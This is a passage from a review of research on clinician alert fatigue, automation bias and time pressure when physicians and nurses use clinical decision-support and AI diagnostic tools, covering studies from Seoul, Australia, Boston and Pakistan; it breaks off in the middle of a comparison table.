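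The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they ignore even those that matter. Few researchers appear to have measured it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure, which was the number of alerts. Override rates alone are not an adequate measure because many overrides are correct. In the 23 studies, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. An override rate above 90% might mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, or that the software keeps flagging drugs the patients have already taken safely.

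As a rough test, Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians would override all types of alert at similar rates if fatigue were the cause, but at different rates if they were choosing which alerts to override. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that physicians in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts over 18 months. The rate was 52% for allergy alerts and 65% for dose alerts. It was 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent.

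So physicians in Seoul were at least partly choosing which alerts to override, and they were more attentive where a mistake would probably do more harm. However, the alerts appeared as a line of text in the ordering screen rather than as a pop-up, and the researchers counted an override whenever the physician left the order unchanged, so some of the overrides may be alerts that nobody noticed.

#### Number of alerts or amount of work

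The closest thing to a direct test of overload comes from primary care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York to compare two possible causes of alert fatigue. If clinicians become desensitised to an alert they have seen too often, acceptance should fall in the months after its launch, whereas if they have too much to sort through, acceptance should fall as alerts, repeats and other work increase.

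Newly launched reminders showed no such decline over time, although only six were suitable for the analysis. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The 30% figure suggests that adding a reminder doesn't increase the number clinicians accept. Clinicians typically received about three reminders per visit. If they accept 20% of them, that is 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, as if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention to divide among reminders. However, this is a comparison between clinicians, so it doesn't prove that adding a reminder would have that effect on any one of them.

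Ancker and colleagues found that the amount of work made no difference, but they measured work as patients and visits per year, so this is not strong evidence against overload. A part-time clinician may have few visits a year and still be overloaded on the days they work. A count over the past hour would be more informative. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals that used a slightly closer measure, alerts per shift. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But this again is a count of alerts rather than patients.

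Emergency clinicians don't dismiss every alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52% of theirs. The difference may reflect patients' drug histories rather than busy clinicians welcoming rare, specific warnings. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had a previous painkiller of this type on record and about 4% when there was none. Family doctors probably saw many patients who had taken the drug without trouble, and emergency clinicians probably saw few.

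### Alerts before and after a working diagnosis

The timing of decision support may matter as much as its volume. *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, by Born, Schwarz and colleagues, reviewed 83 studies of software in emergency departments. The review grouped the software by whether it alerts physicians automatically or they open it themselves, and by whether it helps before or after they have a working diagnosis. The table shows how many of the measured outcomes improved as intended.

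| Type of tool | Before a working diagnosis | After a working diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that appear automatically | 6 of 20 | 35 of 40 |
| Tools that physicians open themselves | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |

Another group of tools gave access to patients' records or made them easier to read. These tools worked at both stages and improved 22 of 25 outcomes.

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. When a patient arrives, the physician has a lot to take in, little time and no diagnosis, and an alert is one more thing to process. Most of the early alerts that did work prompted a single action, such as a lactate test for suspected sepsis. Once the physician has a working diagnosis, they have less to sort out, and an alert about the scan they have just ordered is relevant to the decision they are making. Physicians open a reference tool early because they are unsure,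 and ignore it once they think they know the answer.

This is plausible but still a hypothesis, as Born and colleagues say. They inferred the overload from the stage of care and didn't measure it. The stage of one patient's care is also a poor guide to how busy the physician is, since a physician assessing a new arrival may be responsible for seven other patients at later stages.

Part of the contrast comes from what the studies tried to change. Of the 14 outcomes that early alerts failed to improve, nine were deaths, hospital admissions or length of stay, which are hard to change with any software. An alert can change what a physician does without lowering the death rate, so failures on these nine outcomes don't show that physicians didn't respond to the alerts. Early alerts improved 6 of the other 11 outcomes, which measured what clinicians did and how quickly. Later alerts mostly aimed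 to change which drug or scan the physician ordered.

Early alerts are also harder to get right. Predicting sepsis from incomplete data produces more false alarms than checking a dose against a rule, and some warnings come after treatment has begun. Born and colleagues counted significant results without weighing the quality of the studies, and the bottom row of the table is based on only 14 outcomes. The difference between early and late alerts is probably real but smaller than it looks.

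### What clinicians at Emory said they would use

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey about AI tools among clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of the 57 who answered, 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency care. They said they would trust AI less with sicker patients. The share who would trust it was 75% for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating ward patients, and 44% each for critically ill patients in intensive care and emergency patients without a diagnosis.

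The Seoul physicians overrode fewer alerts for urgent patients, which may be compatible with the Emory finding despite the apparent disagreement. A drug alert applies a fixed rule that the physician can check against the order in seconds, whereas the Emory question was about AI in general and what people thought they would do.

Among respondents, 91% rated it important that a tool not disrupt their work, more than the 88% who said the same of better patient outcomes. In one of 11 follow-up interviews, a nurse said that if developers "make me click more, people will avoid it". Yet 10 of the 11 interviewees preferred an opt-in mock alert to an opt-out version. They wanted both control over the tool and fewer clicks, and these goals conflict. SHAKED gave physicians complete control because they could ignore it, and by the end they ignored it most of the time.

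In the survey, however, effort ranked behind training and trust as a barrier. Of the 22 respondents who had used AI in practice, 12 named insufficient training, 12 named lack of trust, and only 7 named disruption to their work. These are small numbers from volunteers, and the interviews used mock-up alerts, so the findings are a guide to what clinicians find acceptable rather than what they do when the department is full.

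### An explanation based on effort

These findings could be consistent with each other if overload makes people avoid whatever takes effort at that moment. They would then skip a tool that takes effort to consult, but accept an output that takes effort to reject, such as a drafted note. This is an inference that none of the studies above set out to test.

Suppose a physician needs two minutes to consult a chatbot and is willing to spend up to three on a quiet night. On a busy night, when each minute is twice as valuable, they will spend at most a minute and a half, so they don't consult it. Suppose correcting a clumsy passage in a drafted note also takes two minutes, and the physician has the same limits. They would correct the passage on the quiet night and sign the note unchanged on the busy one. The same time pressure would make them use the chatbot less and accept more of the drafted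 note.

Overload also makes unaided thinking worse. If that makes the chatbot's answer worth five minutes on a busy night instead of three, the physician will consult it after all. The explanation therefore predicts falling use only where the burden of using the chatbot grows faster than the need for help. Researchers could use it to explain any result afterwards, unless they time the clicks and corrections before they look at how people behaved.

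Some evidence supports the half about avoiding tools. The decline within shifts in the SHAKED study is consistent with it, if later hours were busier. Shaw and Nave also found a small drop in chatbot use when they put people under time pressure, though that could easily be chance. In one hospital network, uptake of note-writing software was low even though it is supposed to save work. Dismissing pop-ups fits too, because closing one is usually easier than doing what it recommends.

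Born and colleagues' review is the hardest evidence to explain by effort alone. Tools that physicians had to open themselves did well early on, when information overload was supposedly at its worst, and a theory based only on effort would have predicted the opposite. Physicians may have opened the tools only when they were stuck, and a tool can improve prescribing even if people rarely consult it. The theory therefore also has to include how much physicians think they need help, and probably trust, given what the Emory clinicians said.

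The claim that busy clinicians accept more of the outputs that are hard to reject has much weaker support, and none of these studies measured it. The closest evidence is that physicians in Handel and colleagues' study spent less time editing notes under heavy load, but they had written those notes themselves.

A hospital could test both halves by giving the same advice in two forms, assigned at random. In the opt-in form, the physician clicks to see a recommended order. In the preset form, the order is already in the basket, and the physician has to remove it to decline it. The hospital would record how many other patients each physician was handling at the time, and compare the same physician at the same hour of the shift under different loads. The three main accounts predict different results.

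| Account | Acceptance of opt-in advice under heavy load | Acceptance of preset advice under heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Overload makes clinicians lean on software | Rises | Rises |
| Overload makes clinicians tune software out | Falls | Falls |
| Overload makes clinicians avoid effort | Falls | Rises |

If acceptance of the two forms both rose or both fell as load increased, the effort explanation would be wrong, or at least much less important than trust or fatigue. If neither changed, load would matter less than most people in this field assume, and something else would have to explain the fall in SHAKED's use, such as the time of day or a tool that had little to add.

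## How checking weakens under time pressure and multitasking

Much of what researchers know about failures of checking comes from aviation. In an experiment published in 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a simplified flight simulator monitored an automatic system that detected engine faults but sometimes missed one. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of these misses. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they overlooked many, particularly if the system had been consistently reliable until then.

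Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) note in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that automation bias occurs in some single tasks, although the prevailing view became that it arises only when people have several things to do. They suspect that the difficulty of checking the automation matters too. In a later experiment they describe, people were worse at monitoring raw numbers, whose limits they had to remember, than gauges with marked danger zones.

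In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as results of how people divide their attention. In their account, checking a tool competes with everything else a person is doing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as saying that people skip checks especially often under cognitive load. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a usually reliable tool, competing tasks and the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a tool's errors, and an emergency physician with a good tool will meet all three on most evenings.

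Still, the simulator volunteers only had to watch a display, whereas a physician gets separate outputs about different patients and has to look for the evidence on each.

### The four steps of a check

To catch a false sepsis alert, a physician has to notice that the alert needs checking, find the evidence at the bedside and in the chart, compare it with the alert, and be willing to override the software. Failing at any step means missing the false alert. If the steps are independent, a physician who completes each one 90% of the time would catch about 66% of false alerts, and at 80% per step would catch only about 41%.

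A heavy workload could interfere with each step of checking in a different way. Clinicians need spare attention to notice an error, because a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. They need time to find the evidence and working memory to compare it with the output. To override the software, they need enough confidence to act against it, and often an alternative plan.

Stress may weaken some steps of checking more than others. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. By analogy, a busy physician might still open the chart out of habit but understand less of what is in it.

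### Prescribing with alerts that are sometimes wrong

Lyell and colleagues tested how well 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree caught prescribing errors. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine fictional patients. For each patient, they received a short history and a list of drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. They were supposed to prescribe every drug except those they believed to be errors.

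The software was switched off in a third of the cases, flagged the dangerous drug in another third, and missed the dangerous drug but flagged a safe one in the rest. Students could look up any drug in a built-in reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the reference if it conflicted with an alert.

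| Error | No software | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error when the software is silent) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission error when the software flags it) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The correct alerts helped a great deal, so these results are not a case against alerts. If students kept behaving the same way, software would need to be right in only about 41% of cases to avoid increasing the number of dangerous drugs missed. But it would need to be right in about 96% of cases to avoid increasing the number of safe drugs withheld, since students rarely withheld safe drugs on their own.

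The two errors may also have influenced each other. The wrong alert and the missing alert always occurred together, and a student who had just removed the flagged drug might have thought the problem was solved.

#### Interruptions and longer lists

The researchers tried to add load in two ways. In some cases, they interrupted students who were reading about a drug and had them calculate a dose from three pieces of information that they had to find and remember. In others, the list had eight drugs instead of three and the history was more complicated. Neither change significantly affected automation bias. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of the simple cases, 79.3% of the interrupted ones and 75.0% of the complicated ones. They wrongly withheld the safe drug in 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2% of these cases, respectively.

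This is evidence against a simple link between load and automation bias, but it isn't strong. Students without software missed about as many dangerous drugs in complicated cases (48.3%) as in simple ones (45.8%), so the longer lists can't have made the task much harder. The half-finished order was still on the screen after an interruption. Nobody had a time limit or another patient to worry about.

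A second analysis, published in 2018, examined the students' cognitive load in the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. Students found the complicated cases more demanding. But those who missed the dangerous drug experienced less load than those who caught it, while for wrongly withheld drugs there was no difference. Load probably reflected, in part, how much effort students made, since trusting the absence of an alert is easier than reading three drug entries. A survey that found low load among clinicians who miss errors would therefore not prove that overload is harmless.

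### Looking without seeing

The prescribing system also recorded which drug entries students opened and for how long. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to find out where the checks failed.

Some students never started a check. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when the software was switched off. When the software correctly flagged the drug, about as many looked it up as without software. So students with software still checked drugs, but mostly the ones it flagged, which is how an omission error begins.

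Students also read less when the software gave alerts. In cases where they opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it with the software off, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. The share also fell as the number of drugs rose, from 33.6% with three drugs on the list to 19.5% with eight. Typical cases took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three drugs and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, so students read for very roughly 55 and 63 seconds, or about 18 and 8 seconds per drug. Error rates didn't rise to match, but this is the clearest sign in the experiment that people check each item less when there is more to check.

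Most worryingly, many students still made errors after finding the evidence that should have prevented them. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of those who opened the entry that would have revealed the dangerous drug still missed it, and 45.9% of those who looked up the wrongly flagged drug still withheld it. Earlier experiments in aviation and process control found the same pattern, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". These researchers suggest that people who trust the automation think less about the evidence even as they read it.

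That may be true, but the software can't be the whole cause. Without software, 35% of students who opened the right entry still missed the dangerous drug. They may have skimmed the entry or failed to connect it with the patient's history. The software accounts for at most the extra 11 percentage points, and even that comparison is imprecise because students chose when to look. Disproving a false alarm is also harder than confirming a real danger, because the reader has to be sure that no warning in the entry applies.

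These students were not rushed. Checking an output against the evidence depends on the clinician's own judgement, which gets worse under time pressure. In *The PERFORM Study*, obstetrics and gynaecology residents answered 73.2% of clinical scenarios correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time constraints. Language models' accuracy fell less, from 76.9% to 67.5%. A 2024 AHRQ brief cites evidence that overload makes decisions less flexible and encourages default thinking over conscious analysis. When an alert is on the screen, the default is probably to follow its recommendation.

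Clinicians don't always learn from repeated evidence that a tool is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians did a simplified task that showed them an AI's classifications and how each patient fared. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Nobody had told them whether the system was experimental, so they may have assumed it was already validated.

### Doubting the advice and accepting it anyway

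People can also suspect that advice is wrong and still take it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations for short fictional cases. They trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but accepted half of them. The study suggests they may have done so because the recommendations were plausible enough, saved them the effort of reaching a decision, or were hard to check independently. The paper also discusses a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, which found low reliance on AI overall. Dermatologists can check the advice against the skin images themselves, which may make it easier to reject.

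None of these studies varied load when people were deciding whether to override the tool. The best hint comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer under a time limit often failed to find the right one in time. A physician who doubts a sepsis alert but has no time to work out what else is wrong may decide antibiotics are the safer choice.

Overriding more alerts isn't necessarily better. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient already took the drug regularly or because the drug suited the condition they wanted to treat.

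### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were qualified pathologists and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each expert viewed 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can give false negatives on samples with too few tumour cells. Pathologists normally estimate it by eye, and they often disagree.

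All participants first did the task alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI's estimate, its markings of individual cells and some example images to explain its reasoning. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images, with a countdown on the screen. The AI was a real model and its errors were its own, not made up for the study. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

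| Average distance from the true percentage | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. They did slightly better with the AI and a countdown than alone with no time limit, but the AI round always came second, so practice may have helped.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, and those 38 give the study's automation bias rate of about 7%. By this measure, the experts lost more correct answers than they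 gained by following the AI, even though their estimates with AI were closer to the truth on average.

The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in 140 cases, the AI would have misled them in 27% of those. The 7% may also include changes the AI didn't cause, because people's estimates vary from one round to the next. A pathologist who judged an image at 24% one week and 27% two weeks later would count as misled if the AI was also above the threshold, even if they had ignored it. A third round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

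Time pressure didn't change how often the AI's advice led participants to abandon a correct judgement, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each group and standard deviations of 21 and 17 points, the difference could easily be chance.

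#### How far people move towards the advice

A count of overturned judgements ignores smaller shifts. To measure those, researchers use the weight of advice, which compares the first estimate I, the advice A and the final estimate F:

W = (F − I) / (A − I)

It can fall below 0 if someone moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it, and it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

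R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 40%. The table shows both measures for three possible final estimates.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, halfway to the advice | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5 |
| 50%, beyond the advice | 30 / 20 = 1.5 | 30 / (10 + 30) = 0.75 |
| 10%, away from the advice | −10 / 20 = −0.5 | 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25 |

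If the true figure is 15%, moving the estimate to 30% turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. If the AI had estimated 28%, the same weight of 0.5 would have produced a final estimate of 24%, still on the correct side of the threshold. People can therefore give the advice more weight without reversing more of their judgements.

Experts apparently relied more on the AI under time pressure. The mean normalised measure of how far they moved towards its advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a separate statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. For comparison, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54%.

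The rise is plausible but less certain than the p-value suggests. The normalised version of the measure counts any change as some reliance, even a move in the wrong direction (see the bottom row of the table). If hurried estimates are more erratic, the measure can change without the AI having more influence. The statistical model accounts for direction, but the AI's figure and the expert's final figure both depend on what is in the image. The model could therefore give the AI some weight even for an expert who never looked at the AI's figure.

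Relying more on the AI under time pressure may be sensible, because the countdown made the experts less accurate on their own. However, they moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than theirs, though not as far as when it was better. Normalised reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15), about as much as the countdown raised it. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

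### How often wrong advice misleads clinicians

Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with a range of 6% to 11% from *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). That range also describes clinicians who were right until they saw wrong advice. The same review is the source of a widely quoted pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who get 20 decisions in 100 wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. The 26% can't be compared directly with the 7%, because the 7% also depends on how often the tool is wrong.

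Results vary so much between experiments that the pooled estimate is a poor guide to any particular tool. Software errors made the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment 58% more likely to miss a dangerous drug and almost nine times as likely to withhold a safe one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. But in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students.

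Some of this spread probably comes from how the experiments built up trust. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Some comes from differences between participants, since experts and people with more self-confidence tend to resist wrong advice better, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Some estimates are also too high because they lack a comparison group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 57% of physicians' first diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion when they could see it, but 40% matched it even when they couldn't.

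### Why studies of time pressure disagree

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on time pressure. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, whereas Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people an AI's predictions of how students would perform, and those with less time were less able to depart from the predictions. Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure had no significant effect on how much an initial figure influenced consumers' price judgements. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, described earlier, people with a time limit followed right answers less often than people without one, and followed wrong answers no more often.

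One possible reason the results differ is the point at which time runs short. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on AI more if they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and accept its suggestions less blindly if they have enough time afterwards. This fits the four steps. A physician who has already examined the patient has something to compare the alert with, which is also the idea behind tools that make people decide first, and one who has time after the alert can find the evidence. But a shortage of time at either point should increase reliance, so timing might explain why some effects are larger than others, but can't easily explain why Rieger and Manzey found the opposite.

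The effort of using the advice is a more plausible explanation for the difference. The pathologists could use the AI's number on the screen without spending extra time, and they relied on it more under pressure. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chatbot and read its explanation, and they made less use of its good answers. People who have already formed a quick opinion may skip advice that takes time to read. This fits the effort explanation for why clinicians stop using tools, but both explanations may have been fitted to the results in hindsight.

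Some of the disagreement between studies that found more reliance and those that found no change is probably due to researchers measuring different things. A small shift in judgement can be detected when participants give percentages, but not when they answer yes or no. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment would have counted as "no effect" if they had reported only overturned judgements, and as "more reliance" if they had reported only the average shift.

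A better experiment would separately vary the time people have before and after seeing the advice, include some cases where the advice takes effort to read, and report how often people accept right and wrong advice.

### How little of this comes from emergency and intensive care

None of the experiments above that varied time pressure or workload took place in a working emergency department or intensive care unit. Most participants were volunteers at computers, with no real patients at risk.

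A countdown does not closely reproduce the time pressure of a full waiting room, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A pathologist given ten seconds per image gains nothing by finishing in five, whereas an emergency physician who skips a two-minute check can spend that time on the next patient. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate the temptation to skip checks. They may also overstate it, because a wrong estimate in an online experiment has no consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

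*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tested physicians in a more realistic setting, a simulated intensive care unit where they assessed six patients with sepsis using the available data and a mannequin they could examine. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked what fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give over the next hour. The physicians received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations while the researchers tracked their eye movements. This method could show whether a physician looked at the contrary evidence before accepting bad advice. However, the experiment varied the safety of the advice, not how busy the unit was.

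Most trials also provide little evidence of how checking changes as clinicians get used to a tool. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring such changes by comparing, at the same point in the trial, people who have used the tool all along with people who are using it for the first time. Many trials switch the tool on and off from one patient to the next, which can bias the results because a clinician who has grown used to the tool may also behave differently when it is off. The volunteers in 1993 missed the most faults after the automation had been reliable for a while, and an experiment with 20 images would end before most clinicians reached that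 stage with a new tool.

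## What clinicians gain and lose by relying on the tool

Experiments on whether people check a tool's output mostly count the errors that follow when the tool is wrong. Whether clinicians should rely on a tool also depends on how often it is right and how often they would be right without it. Software now does better than physicians on some emergency tasks.

### Diagnosing emergency patients from their records

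The best-known evidence comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers had OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians diagnose 76 emergency patients from the same written records. *Science* published the results in April 2026. With only the information available at triage, the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The model's lead over the better physician was only nine patients, so it could partly be luck.

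Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the study with 79 patients and slightly different percentages. The model and the physicians listed up to five diagnoses at each of three stages: triage, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission. At triage they had the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them, and for about 84% of the lists they said they couldn't tell. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points at triage to 4 at admission, as the records became more complete.

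The comparison was rather unfair to the physicians, who normally see the patient but here couldn't ask a question, press on an abdomen or notice that somebody looked grey. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. At the later stages, the records also contained the treating doctors' reasoning, so the model was partly reworking other people's diagnoses. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the study can't show how well the model would do with people who might safely go home, and assessing those people is a large part of emergency physicians' work.

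Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, made the related point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write a second-opinion list of diagnoses, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often about who goes first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. They also ran a test that may be more important for an emergency physician. They gave a preview version of the model 18 written training cases to see how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss it would list at triage. It listed a median of 92%, not significantly more than physicians did.

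Even so, the evening-shift physician who asked a language model about a young man's abdominal pain has good reason to read its list. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, also suggested in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that a model could check records in the background and point out possible missed diagnoses. Busy physicians who have stopped opening the tool would still get a second opinion, but it would reach them as one more alert.

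### A triage tool for nurses

Unlike the Boston model, the tool that Taylor and colleagues evaluated was used in patients' care. Their study covered 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments. The software recommends a triage level based on a patient's vital signs, complaint and medical history, and the nurse decides whether to follow it. After the departments introduced it, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. iatroX, a medical software vendor, reported these figures in its summary of the paper in *NEJM AI*.

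Triage therefore missed 16.9% of critically ill patients, down from 21.2%, a drop of about a fifth. That is a worthwhile gain unless nurses achieved it simply by rating more people as urgent. The shorter wait is harder to credit to the software, since a better ranking changes who goes first but doesn't add rooms. Staffing, patient numbers and much else can also change between the two periods of a before-and-after study.

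People with a stake in the tool, TriageGO, have also helped evaluate it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation that Taylor co-wrote, has eight authors, three of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher. Independent evidence would be more convincing, but this is still one of the few large studies in which emergency staff used a tool on real patients and apparently did better. The tool gives advice unasked, and the advice is easy to accept, which helps patients when it is good.

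### Good advice that physicians don't use

Outside emergency care, one large randomised trial provides stronger evidence for handing work over to a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening programme that assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two people. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. False alarms and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial didn't measure deaths.

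Decision-support tools have helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

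Automation bias can't be the main reason the physicians scored below the model, because copying its answers would have given them far higher scores. Perhaps they asked it poor questions or trusted their own first idea too much. A reader who worries only about over-reliance would miss this kind of loss, because a physician who ignores a correct suggestion leaves no trace that looks like a software problem.

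### The trial of planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested the opposite danger in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, about 12 minutes each, which is generous by emergency standards. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

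The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. Three blinded physicians then scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
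| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model. The effect on those who read the errors was therefore presumably larger than these averages. The same researchers later tested warning signals as a remedy.

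The physicians in the second group probably still got the diagnosis right more often than not on the three cases with planted errors, though, so they weren't simply copying the advice. If they did as well as the first group on the three cases with good advice, they must have scored about 62% on the three with errors, because the average of 84.9% and 61.7% is 73.3%. The same calculation for first-choice diagnoses also gives about 62%.

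#### What the comparison group had

Summaries of this trial often give the gap as the damage done by bad advice. But the comparison group had correct advice, not no advice. When the researchers replaced a good recommendation with a bad one, they did two things to the physician: they took away help and they added a misleading suggestion. The gap is the sum of both effects:

gap = (score with good advice − score with no advice) + (score with no advice − score with bad advice)

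Only the second part is harm from bad advice. Nearly all of the 11.6-point gap is harm if these physicians would have scored 84% unaided, but almost none of it is if they would have scored 73%, because then the errors only took away the benefit of the tool. The trial can't show which is true, since no group worked without the model.

Two experiments described earlier did include people without any advice, so it's possible to split their gaps.

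| Experiment | Correct with good advice | Correct with no advice | Correct with bad advice | Harm from bad advice as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
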